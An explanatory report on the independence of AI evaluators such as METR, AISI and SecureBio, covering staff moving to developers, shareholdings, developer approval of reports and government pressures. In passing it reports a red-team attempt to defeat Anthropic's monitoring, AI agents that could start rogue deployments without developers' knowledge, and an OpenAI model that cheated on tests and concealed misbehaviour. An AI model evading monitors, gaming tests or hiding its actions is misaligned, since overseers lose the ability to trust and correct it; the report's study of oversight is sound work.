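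There appears to be no public count of these moves. Most known cases involve prominent people whom journalists follow, while a junior tester who joins a developer may go unnoticed. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the people who leave AISI or METR go to companies their former employer has tested. In the United States, credit rating agencies must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when certain staff leave for a company the agency has rated, and the SEC publishes the reports. An AI evaluator could publish similar information in a short yearly table, without naming junior staff.

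### Shares, and what Anthropic's listing changes

A former employee who still holds shares in a developer has a direct financial interest in its success. AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares, and people who leave usually keep those they have earned.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that price, a former employee with 10,000 shares would own $830,000 of stock and would lose $41,500 if a damaging evaluation cut the share price by 5 per cent.

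The listing makes this conflict easier to remove. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits it, so a recruit might be unable to sell even if the evaluator required it. Anyone can sell listed shares through a broker, although early shareholders often have to wait about six months after a listing. Once any wait is over, an evaluator has little reason to let someone who tests Anthropic's models keep Anthropic shares.

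Selling the shares could still be expensive. American law often lets federal employees postpone capital gains tax when they sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, but METR's staff have no such relief. A recruit who joined Anthropic early might owe tax on almost the whole value of their shares. An evaluator hiring them could set a deadline for selling and keep them off evaluations of Anthropic's models until they have sold.

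Anthropic's listing also creates a problem for staff who have never worked there. An unpublished evaluation may now be inside information, and a tester who traded on it, or tipped off a friend who did, could break securities law. Google, Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, but a bad result for one AI model matters less to them because they have other large businesses. Evaluators now need trading rules like those at audit firms, covering everyone who sees a draft.

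Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive. A tester with Anthropic shares could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation of that organisation. As worded, the rule does not cover shares in the organisation's competitors. A simpler and safer rule would bar testers from holding shares in any AI developer, except through broad investment funds.

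### Does hope of a job make people lenient?

A tester can have more to lose from a harsh report if they hope to work for the developer than if they own its shares. Suppose the developer would pay the tester $400,000 a year more than the evaluator does, for three years, and a harsh report would lower the chance of an offer by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1.2 million, or $60,000, which is more than the loss on the shares in the earlier example. The tester also has nothing to declare, because the developer has not offered them a job yet.

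Researchers have studied this incentive in other professions by reviewing the earlier work of people who later joined companies they had assessed. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts became more generous to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated, so general optimism cannot explain the result.

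In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted over 10 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The patent office ended up issuing lower-quality patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

The leniency towards other possible employers is the more worrying finding for AI. It suggests that an examiner can become lenient without a job offer or even a particular firm in mind. The best-paid alternative jobs for AI evaluators are at a handful of developers, all of which they may test. If an evaluator were equally lenient towards all of them, comparing that evaluator's reports on different companies would not reveal it.

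*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found the reverse among SEC lawyers. It traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and judged toughness by results such as how much money the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive. Lawyers who later left for private law firms tended to have got tougher results. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) similarly found that investment banks were more likely to hire credit analysts whose ratings had been more accurate.

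None of these studies assigned people to careers at random, and ambitious people may both work harder and leave sooner. Still, the results are compatible if the effect of a future job depends on what the next employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win such cases, and a lawyer can show that skill by winning them for the SEC. A company that wants a higher credit rating benefits directly from a generous analyst.

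Developers hire people who can find dangerous faults in models, so a tester who breaks a model's safeguards also improves their job prospects. The hope of a job therefore probably encourages rigorous testing, but it is less likely to encourage a tester to write that a launch should wait or that managers gave misleading answers. People who negotiate access or run an institute can also offer employers contacts and knowledge of how a government makes decisions. Being tough does less for their careers, so their job moves deserve more scrutiny than testers' do.

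### Friendships and a common outlook

A tester who sells their shares in a developer and rules out a future job there may still have friends at the company. METR is unusually candid about working relationships in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR acknowledged that its need for strong relationships with the companies affected some judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

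Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing, but METR was deciding which claims were weak while hoping to work with the same companies again, and it may not have applied the same test to flattering claims. A colleague with no contact with the companies could check for this by marking which claims in a draft needed more evidence, without knowing whether the companies would like them.

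The relationships also have practical benefits. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise in which a METR researcher tried to defeat the company's monitoring systems. Without that contact, METR might never have discovered the faults it found.

Some ties to AI companies come through the funders of safety work. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later joined the company, according to Fortune (2025). Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main donor, so an Epoch researcher who criticised Anthropic could be criticising people close to one of that donor's founders. These ties do not show that Coefficient Giving favours Anthropic.

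People who share an outlook can make mistakes because of it, even if they have never met. This is the everyday form of what Kwak called cultural capture. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research worth doing fitted better inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks a mixture of practical advantage, culture and groupthink limits the companies' safety work to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

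An evaluator that hires mainly from AI developers may share their assumptions. It could test a developer's chosen safeguards thoroughly but rarely ask whether a different kind was needed. Hiring some people from other fields would help. METR (2026) reported in June that its recent recruits included graduates of top PhD programmes, and government institutes can also recruit from intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. These recruits have loyalties too, but fewer of those loyalties are to developers.

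### When developers pay more

Competition for staff can weaken an evaluator even if nobody's judgement is biased. In August 2026 METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find enough people for its team of 35, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes said that METR could now raise the money it needed, but that the shortage of talent limited its growth. METR had cited "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies in its earlier fundraising post.

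METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. It later offered $402,048 to $578,583 for a computer forensics job, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post that is scathing about METR's independence. But base salaries exclude shares, which METR cannot offer because it is a non-profit.

Governments pay much less. AISI's advertisements for technical staff have typically offered between about £65,000 and £145,000, and most American federal salaries cannot go much above $200,000. The American institute's whole $10 million allocation would pay for 17 people at $578,583, the top of METR's range for the forensics post, and leave almost nothing for computing power.

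Such gaps tend to widen when an industry is doing well. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators from a large sample of CVs. More regulators left for the private sector during booms, and the better educated didn't stay as long. If evaluators follow the same pattern, they will lose their best people when developers are releasing the most models.

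A tester who leaves for a developer also knows which tests the evaluator runs and which faults it usually misses. A confidentiality agreement can stop the tester from handing over documents, but the tester will still remember how the evaluations work. In an extreme case of the same problem, KPMG used former oversight staff to learn which audits would be inspected. Evaluators can limit the damage by changing their private test questions after someone with access to them leaves.

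Large salaries at a charity like METR give staff some independence, because someone who already earns enough has less to gain from pleasing a developer. Donors may still find these salaries extravagant. Money cannot close the whole gap with developers, so evaluators also compete for staff by offering freedom to publish and a sense of public purpose. Irving called AISI his favourite job to date.

### What the present rules cover

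METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessment itself, so readers see the warning next to the finding it may have affected. Apollo's rule is stricter for people with a financial interest because it removes them from the evaluation. Apollo's published summary of its policy does not mention former employers, partners who work for a developer, or staff looking for a job at one.

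Recusal suits a single tester on a large team but is much harder for an organisation's leader, who influences budgets and careers as well as individual decisions. Staff may soften a report to please their boss even if the boss never reads it. Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, while working for Anthropic, whose technology ARIA licenses. A government department reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would step back from business where a conflict could arise. Senior MPs objected, and Clifford announced his resignation as chair five days after starting at Anthropic. The Next Web found no evidence of improper conduct.

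The Business Appointment Rules can require British civil servants to get approval for an outside job for up to two years after they leave. The government may impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby it. The rules are strictest for the most senior officials, while junior staff have to apply only in certain circumstances, such as after significant dealings with the new employer. Enforcement has long been weak, because a department has little power over former staff. In October 2025 the government abolished the committee that had vetted the most senior appointments and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission.

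American law is more detailed and carries criminal penalties. Federal employees may not take part in a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules generally keep new employees away from specific matters involving a former employer for one year, unless their agency authorises an exception. After leaving government, employees may never represent someone else before it on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they had a substantial part. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year.

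These laws restrict what former officials can do for a new employer, but generally do not stop them from taking the job. A director of the American institute can sign an agreement with a developer and later work there, as long as somebody else deals with the institute for the developer. The financial rules also exempt small holdings in listed companies, with the limit long set at $15,000 for matters such as an evaluation of one developer. The exemption did not cover Anthropic shares while the company was private, so its listing has slightly loosened the rule for those shares.

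The staff of METR, Apollo and SecureBio are not civil servants, so neither country's rules apply to them. They have to follow only their employers' policies and their contracts.

### Cooling-off periods in a small field

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for cooling-off periods before people assess a company they have worked for and before they join a company they have assessed. Its main recommendations do not set a length for these periods. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked for the firm on the company's audit in the previous year.

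The usual objection to waiting periods is that AI has too few experts to make any of them wait. Similarly, City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* attributes the movement of people between government and technology companies in Britain partly to a small pool of talent. The strength of the objection depends on what the waiting period forbids.

Suppose a researcher leaves one of five developers, spends three years at an evaluator and would normally divide the time equally among all five. A rule against assessing any developer for the first year would rule out a third of the researcher's normal work. A rule against assessing only the former employer would affect a fifth of that year, or about 7 per cent of the three years, and the researcher could spend that time on the other four developers. So a one-year bar limited to the former employer seems practical,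 even for a small evaluator.

A one-year wait before evaluating a former employer excludes researchers from the one company they know from the inside. A former Anthropic engineer may know which safety claims depend on a system that often fails, but Anthropic may have replaced that system by the time the year is up. One proposal is to let recent employees serve as specialists but not as lead auditors. They could explain how the company works and suggest where to look, while someone without that history chose the tests, judged the results and signed the report.

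This is a sensible compromise if the evaluator keeps a record of the specialist's advice. A specialist can bias an assessment just by telling colleagues that something is not worth checking, so the lead auditor should have to give a separate reason for dropping any line of inquiry on the specialist's advice. Specialists should also sell their shares before they start advising, because they don't need to own stock to use their inside knowledge.

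Waiting periods for people leaving an evaluator are harder to impose. METR is based in California, where the law generally voids contracts that restrict where people work after they leave. A developer could promise not to hire its recent assessors, but agreements between employers not to recruit each other's staff can breach competition law. An evaluator could pay departing staff not to work for a year, which could cost METR as much as $578,583 for one person. Fewer young researchers would apply to an evaluator if they knew the job would keep them from joining the best-paying employers for a year or more after they left.

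A lighter rule would require staff to tell the evaluator as soon as they began talking to a developer about a job, and to stop work on that developer's models the same day. American officials are already subject to a similar rule. It would miss people who only hope for a job, but it would keep testers from working on a company's models while negotiating a salary with that company, which is when the risk is greatest.

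Evaluators could also check a person's work after they leave. When someone leaves a credit rating agency for a company whose rating they helped decide within the previous year, US law requires the agency to review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating, and to revise it if necessary. An AI evaluator could have a colleague reread the leaver's recent assessments of the new employer, compare the drafts with the published versions and repeat the most important tests. Repeating tests would require the developer to keep the tested version of the model, but the review would not stop anyone from changing jobs.

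## Checking who controls the published report

An evaluator's honest conclusion can go unpublished, because the developer may have the right to approve the report, remove parts of it, or withdraw before publication. METR has described its terms in unusual detail, and they have changed a good deal since 2023.

### From confidential pilots to approved reports

METR first tested commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in early 2023, when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in its own system card and acknowledged there that the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version.

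Some people mistook this work for an audit. METR later said that it had audited neither model, and described the tests as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. The correction mattered because the team had no right to warn the public, even if it found a serious danger.

By August 2025, when METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5, it was publishing under its own name, but OpenAI reviewed the text first. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence". Lucas Sato of METR later listed on LessWrong what METR had redacted: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI. Sato said none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

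The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about matters METR could not test itself. METR told supporters in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading. So METR relied on evidence that readers could not see in full.

The same problem came up in November 2025, in METR's report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time METR printed a summary of OpenAI's assurances, which it said it had not verified. One was that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR also projected that, for the next six months, OpenAI's models would probably fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled human more than 20 hours. It considered this limit justified partly because of confidential information from OpenAI, which readers could not evaluate.

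OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve that report. According to METR, the two sides had an "informal understanding" that the team would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR said it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

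An informal understanding is easy to keep when the findings are mild, and METR had found the model low-risk. It would be much harder to keep if METR wanted to write, days before a launch, that the launch should wait. A developer could then hold up the report without refusing approval, just by taking too long to read the draft. METR sent OpenAI its draft on 14 November and published on the 19th.

METR avoids the approval problem when it tests a model without the developer's help. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, on METR's website, lists 15 evaluation reports and marks three as having no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR does this work after a model is released, so it can write what it likes but cannot warn anyone beforehand.

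### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026, METR began a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up the right to approve the final publication. METR assessed how each company used AI agents internally, instead of testing one model before its launch. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, reports that METR hired it to help negotiate the agreements and that the public report ran to more than 300 pages.

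The work went in this order:

1. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report covering all four.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft.

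Each company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the first of its non-public facts for publication. The private reports came before these approvals, so a company could have withdrawn because it disliked METR's assessment of it.

The private reports let METR be blunter and let a company correct misunderstandings before they become public. But findings about one company may then stay private. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it let them anonymise non-public information. A minister would therefore struggle to learn from the public report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

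The right to approve facts also gives a company some influence over conclusions. Suppose METR concluded from a company's own count that the company's monitoring missed many serious incidents. The company could not remove the conclusion, but it could refuse to let METR publish the count. METR would then have to make the claim without its best evidence, or drop it. METR says it did remove some interesting details that supported its key claims.

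METR opened with a statement to tell readers whether such gaps mattered. It said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Readers with a different question, such as whether a thief could steal the models, learn little from the statement. Sato's list for GPT-5 was more useful in one respect, because it identified the kind of material removed. A similar list for each company would have revealed few secrets.

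METR sent the companies a draft in the final week as a courtesy. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for permission, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied. This seems a good arrangement, because a company can correct errors and can't easily complain afterwards that it wasn't consulted. METR could improve it with very little effort by publishing a list of the edits, so that readers could judge whether they were minor.

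METR concedes that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decision to leave out the unflattering claims. It also offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and was slower to contest redactions. METR nevertheless stands by its claims and conclusions. It says the omitted claims were hard to defend and had little relevance to its main assessment, and that it flagged the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

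That defence is plausible, since the main finding was unflattering to the companies. METR thought that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" without human knowledge or permission. The redaction statement warrants more caution, because the same need for good relationships could have affected which redactions METR considered important. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure to the assessor and to the public.

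METR was less forthcoming with its supporters. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but did not mention the silent exit or the redactions. A donor who read only that update would have had a more favorable impression of the study than someone who read the summary in the study's own report.

### How missing findings change what a clean report means

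Readers usually take a clean report as evidence about one model and a series of clean reports as evidence about the industry. Silent exits and softened wording can mislead them about both, and a hypothetical example shows by how much.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 assessments, the developer has a serious flaw in 200. The evaluator finds the flaw 70 per cent of the time, so it catches 140 and misses 60. It never reports a flaw that isn't there. If it always publishes what it finds, 860 reports are clean. The flaw is present in 60 of those cases, so the chance of a flaw despite a clean report is 60/860, or 7.0 per cent.

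Suppose half of the 140 findings end in a silent exit, and the evaluator softens another 30 per cent until they read as clean.

| Out of 1,000 assessments | Every finding published | With exits and softening |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a serious flaw | 140 | 28 |
| Reports that read as clean | 860 | 902 |
| Clean-looking reports where a flaw exists | 60 | 102 |
| Assessments with no report | 0 | 70 |

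The chance of a flaw behind a clean-looking report rises to 102/902, or 11.3 per cent. Only 28 of the 930 published reports (3 per cent) are adverse, although the evaluator found a flaw in 14 per cent of its assessments. Someone who read all the published reports would probably conclude that serious flaws were rare.

The entire rise from 7.0 to 11.3 per cent comes from softening. If half the findings ended in silent exit and the evaluator softened none, there would still be 860 clean reports, with 60 unreported flaws among the models they cover. Exits hide the developers that left and make the industry look safer than it is. A business choosing a model with a clean report should therefore worry mostly about softening, while a legislator deciding whether the industry needs regulating should also worry about exits.

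Nobody outside knows the real rates. An exit rate is especially hard to estimate because a company that leaves silently does not appear in any published count, and rumours are unlikely to reveal its exit. At METR, only the researchers directly involved are meant to know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and even they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR tells staff to comment on developers only from public information. Its list of slips to avoid includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something, since that also gives information away. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they mean that a journalist who asks METR whether a company dropped out should not expect an answer.

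### Naming the participants first

If an evaluator names the participating companies before testing starts, readers will notice when one is missing from the final report. How much they can infer from its absence depends on how often companies withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a staff shortage or a dispute over trade secrets.

In the example, suppose that 5 per cent of the 860 developers without an adverse finding also leave. That adds 43 exits, including three where the evaluator missed a serious flaw. Of the 113 developers that have now left, 73 have a serious flaw. For a reader who sees that a named participant has left, the chance of a serious flaw is therefore 73/113, or about 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the assessment.

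Without the announcement, the reader can't distinguish a developer that left from one that never joined. Suppose another 1,000 developers never joined, and a fifth of them have a serious flaw. Then 273 of the 1,113 absent developers have a flaw. That is about 25 per cent, barely higher than the starting figure, so a developer's absence is almost no evidence that it has a flaw.

Announcing the names would probably also change which developers leave. A developer with a good result would have a strong reason to stay, because leaving would make people suspect it of hiding a bad one. Any developer that still left would then look even more suspicious.

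Developers might refuse to join if the report would name any that withdrew. Four companies were handing over internal information through a process that had no precedent, and METR might not have recruited them without offering them the option to withdraw. That is a fair defence of a first pilot, but a weaker one for later rounds, when the companies know what to expect. If developers still would not agree, an evaluator could publish only totals, such as "five began and four finished". With so few developers, people would try to guess which one left, but legislators would at least learn how often companies leave.

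Anthropic has since come close to naming itself in advance. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, so people would know whom to ask if the reports failed to appear.

### Better terms in some reports than in others

The terms of the May report did not carry over to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol barely a month later, when OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the text. METR (2026) repeated its earlier explanation almost word for word, including the informal understanding and OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions.

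OpenAI let METR report that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools, and that the model had sometimes concealed misbehaviour. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not use its review to remove everything unflattering. But METR judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to approve a conclusion that could have delayed the release.

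The terms for reviews of Anthropic's work changed within weeks. Five days after Anthropic's October announcement, METR published a review that the company had commissioned on older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different in future.

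For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This helps readers because the company can protect its secrets without preventing the evaluator from warning them when a conclusion relies on missing information.

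The review also showed why it helps to have an outsider read both the public and private versions of a company's document. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

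Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so an outsider comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. But the public version did not include the company's doubt. Brinsa complains that even after METR's review, the public received a verdict without most of the evidence behind it.

A redaction leaves a gap that somebody can ask about, but material that a company never put in the document does not. When METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the section relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal tests and a survey of how the company used its models. METR said that it did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Even when a report has no redactions, readers should therefore check how much of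 its argument rests on unpublished data.

In an earlier review for Anthropic, METR commented on whether the company's planned redactions were appropriate. An evaluator could do the same for omissions by listing the most important unpublished evidence and saying whether the company had a good reason to keep it private.

### The evaluator's own report and the system card

Some outside evaluators' findings reach the public only through the developer's system card, as those from the first GPT-4 tests did. The developer decides how much of the evaluator's work to include and what to print beside it, so it can mislead readers without printing anything false. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model correctly answers 40 per cent of questions about dangerous viruses, and that the correct answers include the step where amateurs most often fail. The developer could print the percentage, which sounds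 low, and omit the more alarming finding about that step.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This goes beyond what the AEF-1 standard requires. A developer sees the report beforehand and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but it has no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it publishes corrections if it discovers errors.

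These terms are stronger than the ones METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least as SecureBio describes them. Both organisations tested that model before release, so OpenAI was evidently willing to work with an evaluator that insisted on controlling its own write-up. But the two may not have seen equally sensitive information. METR had received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its internal practices and some internal incident reports, and a company has more reason to want approval over a report based on that material than over one based on test scores.

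SecureBio has kept some discretion over what it publishes. It publishes where it considers public disclosure appropriate, and says it will continue to release its own reports "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity". If no report appears, readers may not know whether SecureBio found something too dangerous to publish or saw no need for a report. It could remove the doubt by publishing at least a paragraph after every assessment, giving the dates, the version tested, and whether the developer's account of the findings was fair.

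The system card is still worth reading when the evaluator has published its own report. Sato pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 was clearer than METR's report about which version METR had tested. Readers can also learn something about the developer by comparing the two documents, for example if the developer leaves out a warning that the evaluator gave.

### What evaluators have good reason to withhold

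Evaluators should not be required to publish everything. Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out the main dangers of doing so in a guide for an international network of government evaluators. Some test sets contain detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models.

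Evaluators can often describe such material without releasing it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that they explain how they built and validated a sensitive dataset, and perhaps include invented examples. It recommends giving the public enough detail to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls, and the developer might need a full account of each weakness to fix it. ISED's general advice is still to be as open as possible, and to disclose any relationship with the developer.

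Trade secrets are the other main reason for redaction. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly. METR agrees that it is very reasonable for developers to check evaluators' reports for sensitive intellectual property, and says developers share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential. An evaluator that refused all confidentiality would probably have much less information when testing models.

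Commercial sensitivity is much easier to abuse than danger as a reason for withholding findings, because almost any bad news about a product is commercially sensitive. It therefore makes sense for different people to judge each reason. SecureBio decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish, using either a set of topics that models should refuse to discuss or advice from academics, civil society and governments. The developer is better placed to identify its own trade secrets, but it should not have the final say on whether a fact is secret or merely embarrassing. If the evaluator and developer cannot agree, a lawyer or retired judge whom both accepted in advance could read the passage and decide within a few days.

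Even justified redactions do some harm, and they do more in AI than in an older profession such as accounting. Accountants who sign a company's accounts follow methods that other accountants know, so an investor can get some reassurance from the signature without seeing the ledgers. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI has no methods as settled as these, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

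Under Anthropic's plan, a few evaluators see almost everything and give the public their evidence and "reasoned conclusions". This is a large improvement on having only the company's word. But there is a serious objection: two competent teams could read the same incident logs and disagree about how worried to be, and if only one team has the logs, the other has no chance to disagree. For ordinary incidents, the company could publish the logs after removing customers' names and technical secrets.

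When an evaluator can't publish its full report, a government institute could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether it agrees that the missing material does not alter the conclusions. AISI has the security clearances and expertise to do this for METR, although its opinion would be more credible if it did not also help to fund METR. The evaluator could also replace each missing passage with a short label giving its length, its subject and the reason for its removal, such as "half a page on monitoring failures, withheld as a trade secret", so that readers could ask the company to justify the redaction.

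## Checking what the government wants from its own institute

A government institute does not need developers' fees, but it depends on ministers, who set its remit and budget, choose its director, and can usually decide whether it publishes its findings. These ministers may also want the companies it tests to build data centres in the country or help the country stay ahead of China, and a damaging report could make that harder.

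### Britain's new name and its deals with developers

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

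Despite its change of name, the AI Security Institute still lists research on whether AI could escape human control, manipulate people or weaken their autonomy. In 2025 it published a study that found chatbots could change people's political opinions, according to The New York Times. But ministers had ruled out two subjects by announcement, without a vote in Parliament, and could rule out others in the same way.

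On the day of the renaming, the government also signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using Anthropic's models in public services. In July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI that covered sharing technical information with AISI, but also possible investment in British data centres and the use of OpenAI's products across government. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to expand its research with AISI as part of a wider partnership that included an automated laboratory in Britain.

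Under such deals, a minister who receives a bad finding about OpenAI's next model may also be hoping for investment from OpenAI. There is no public evidence that this has changed a finding, and AISI broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model months after the memorandum. That is reassuring about the testers but weaker evidence about ministers, who had no reason to object to a fault that OpenAI could quietly fix.

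Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the science and technology department, which was also responsible for attracting AI companies and encouraging businesses to adopt their products. AISI then moved to the centre of government, but the Prime Minister wants investment too. The New York Times traces the institute's origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

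AISI's access to models may also depend on a foreign government. Anthropic told the European Commission it needed American permission to share its Mythos model, according to CNBC's sources, as quoted by PPC Land (2026). The Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June 2026, about two months after AISI tested the model. If the US government controls who outside the country can see the most capable American models, AISI could lose access by embarrassing the White House, even if the developer wanted to keep sharing.

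### What protects a British finding

AISI's findings have very little legal protection. Parliament has not passed a law that establishes the institute, guarantees its budget or requires it to publish. The civil service code forbids its staff to mislead ministers or the public, but a minister can keep a report private without asking anyone to falsify it. Anyone can request the report under freedom of information law, but the government can refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial interests, and many AISI reports involve both.

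British law treats official statistics differently. Since the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, statisticians have answered to a board outside ministers' control, and professional rules let them decide when to publish. A chancellor cannot delay an unwelcome inflation figure until after an election. No equivalent rule would stop a minister from delaying an AISI report until after an investment announcement.

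AISI already keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. Some of that secrecy is sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether AISI withheld a report because publishing it would be dangerous or a minister withheld it because it was awkward.

### American testers and American industry

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said for too long, people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

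CAISI's duties as industry's contact point in government can conflict. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also represents American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. If CAISI published a finding that an American model gave useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, it would undermine its own work abroad, because a European regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model.

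The British institute has no such duty in its remit, and it has more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, adds to its $10 million allocation. Even on that count, AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

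An institute this small can lose a lot when a few people leave, and CAISI lost two leaders in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns used to work. The Commerce Department knew about that job when it chose Burns. It could have addressed reasonable concerns about putting a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models by keeping Burns out of decisions about the company.

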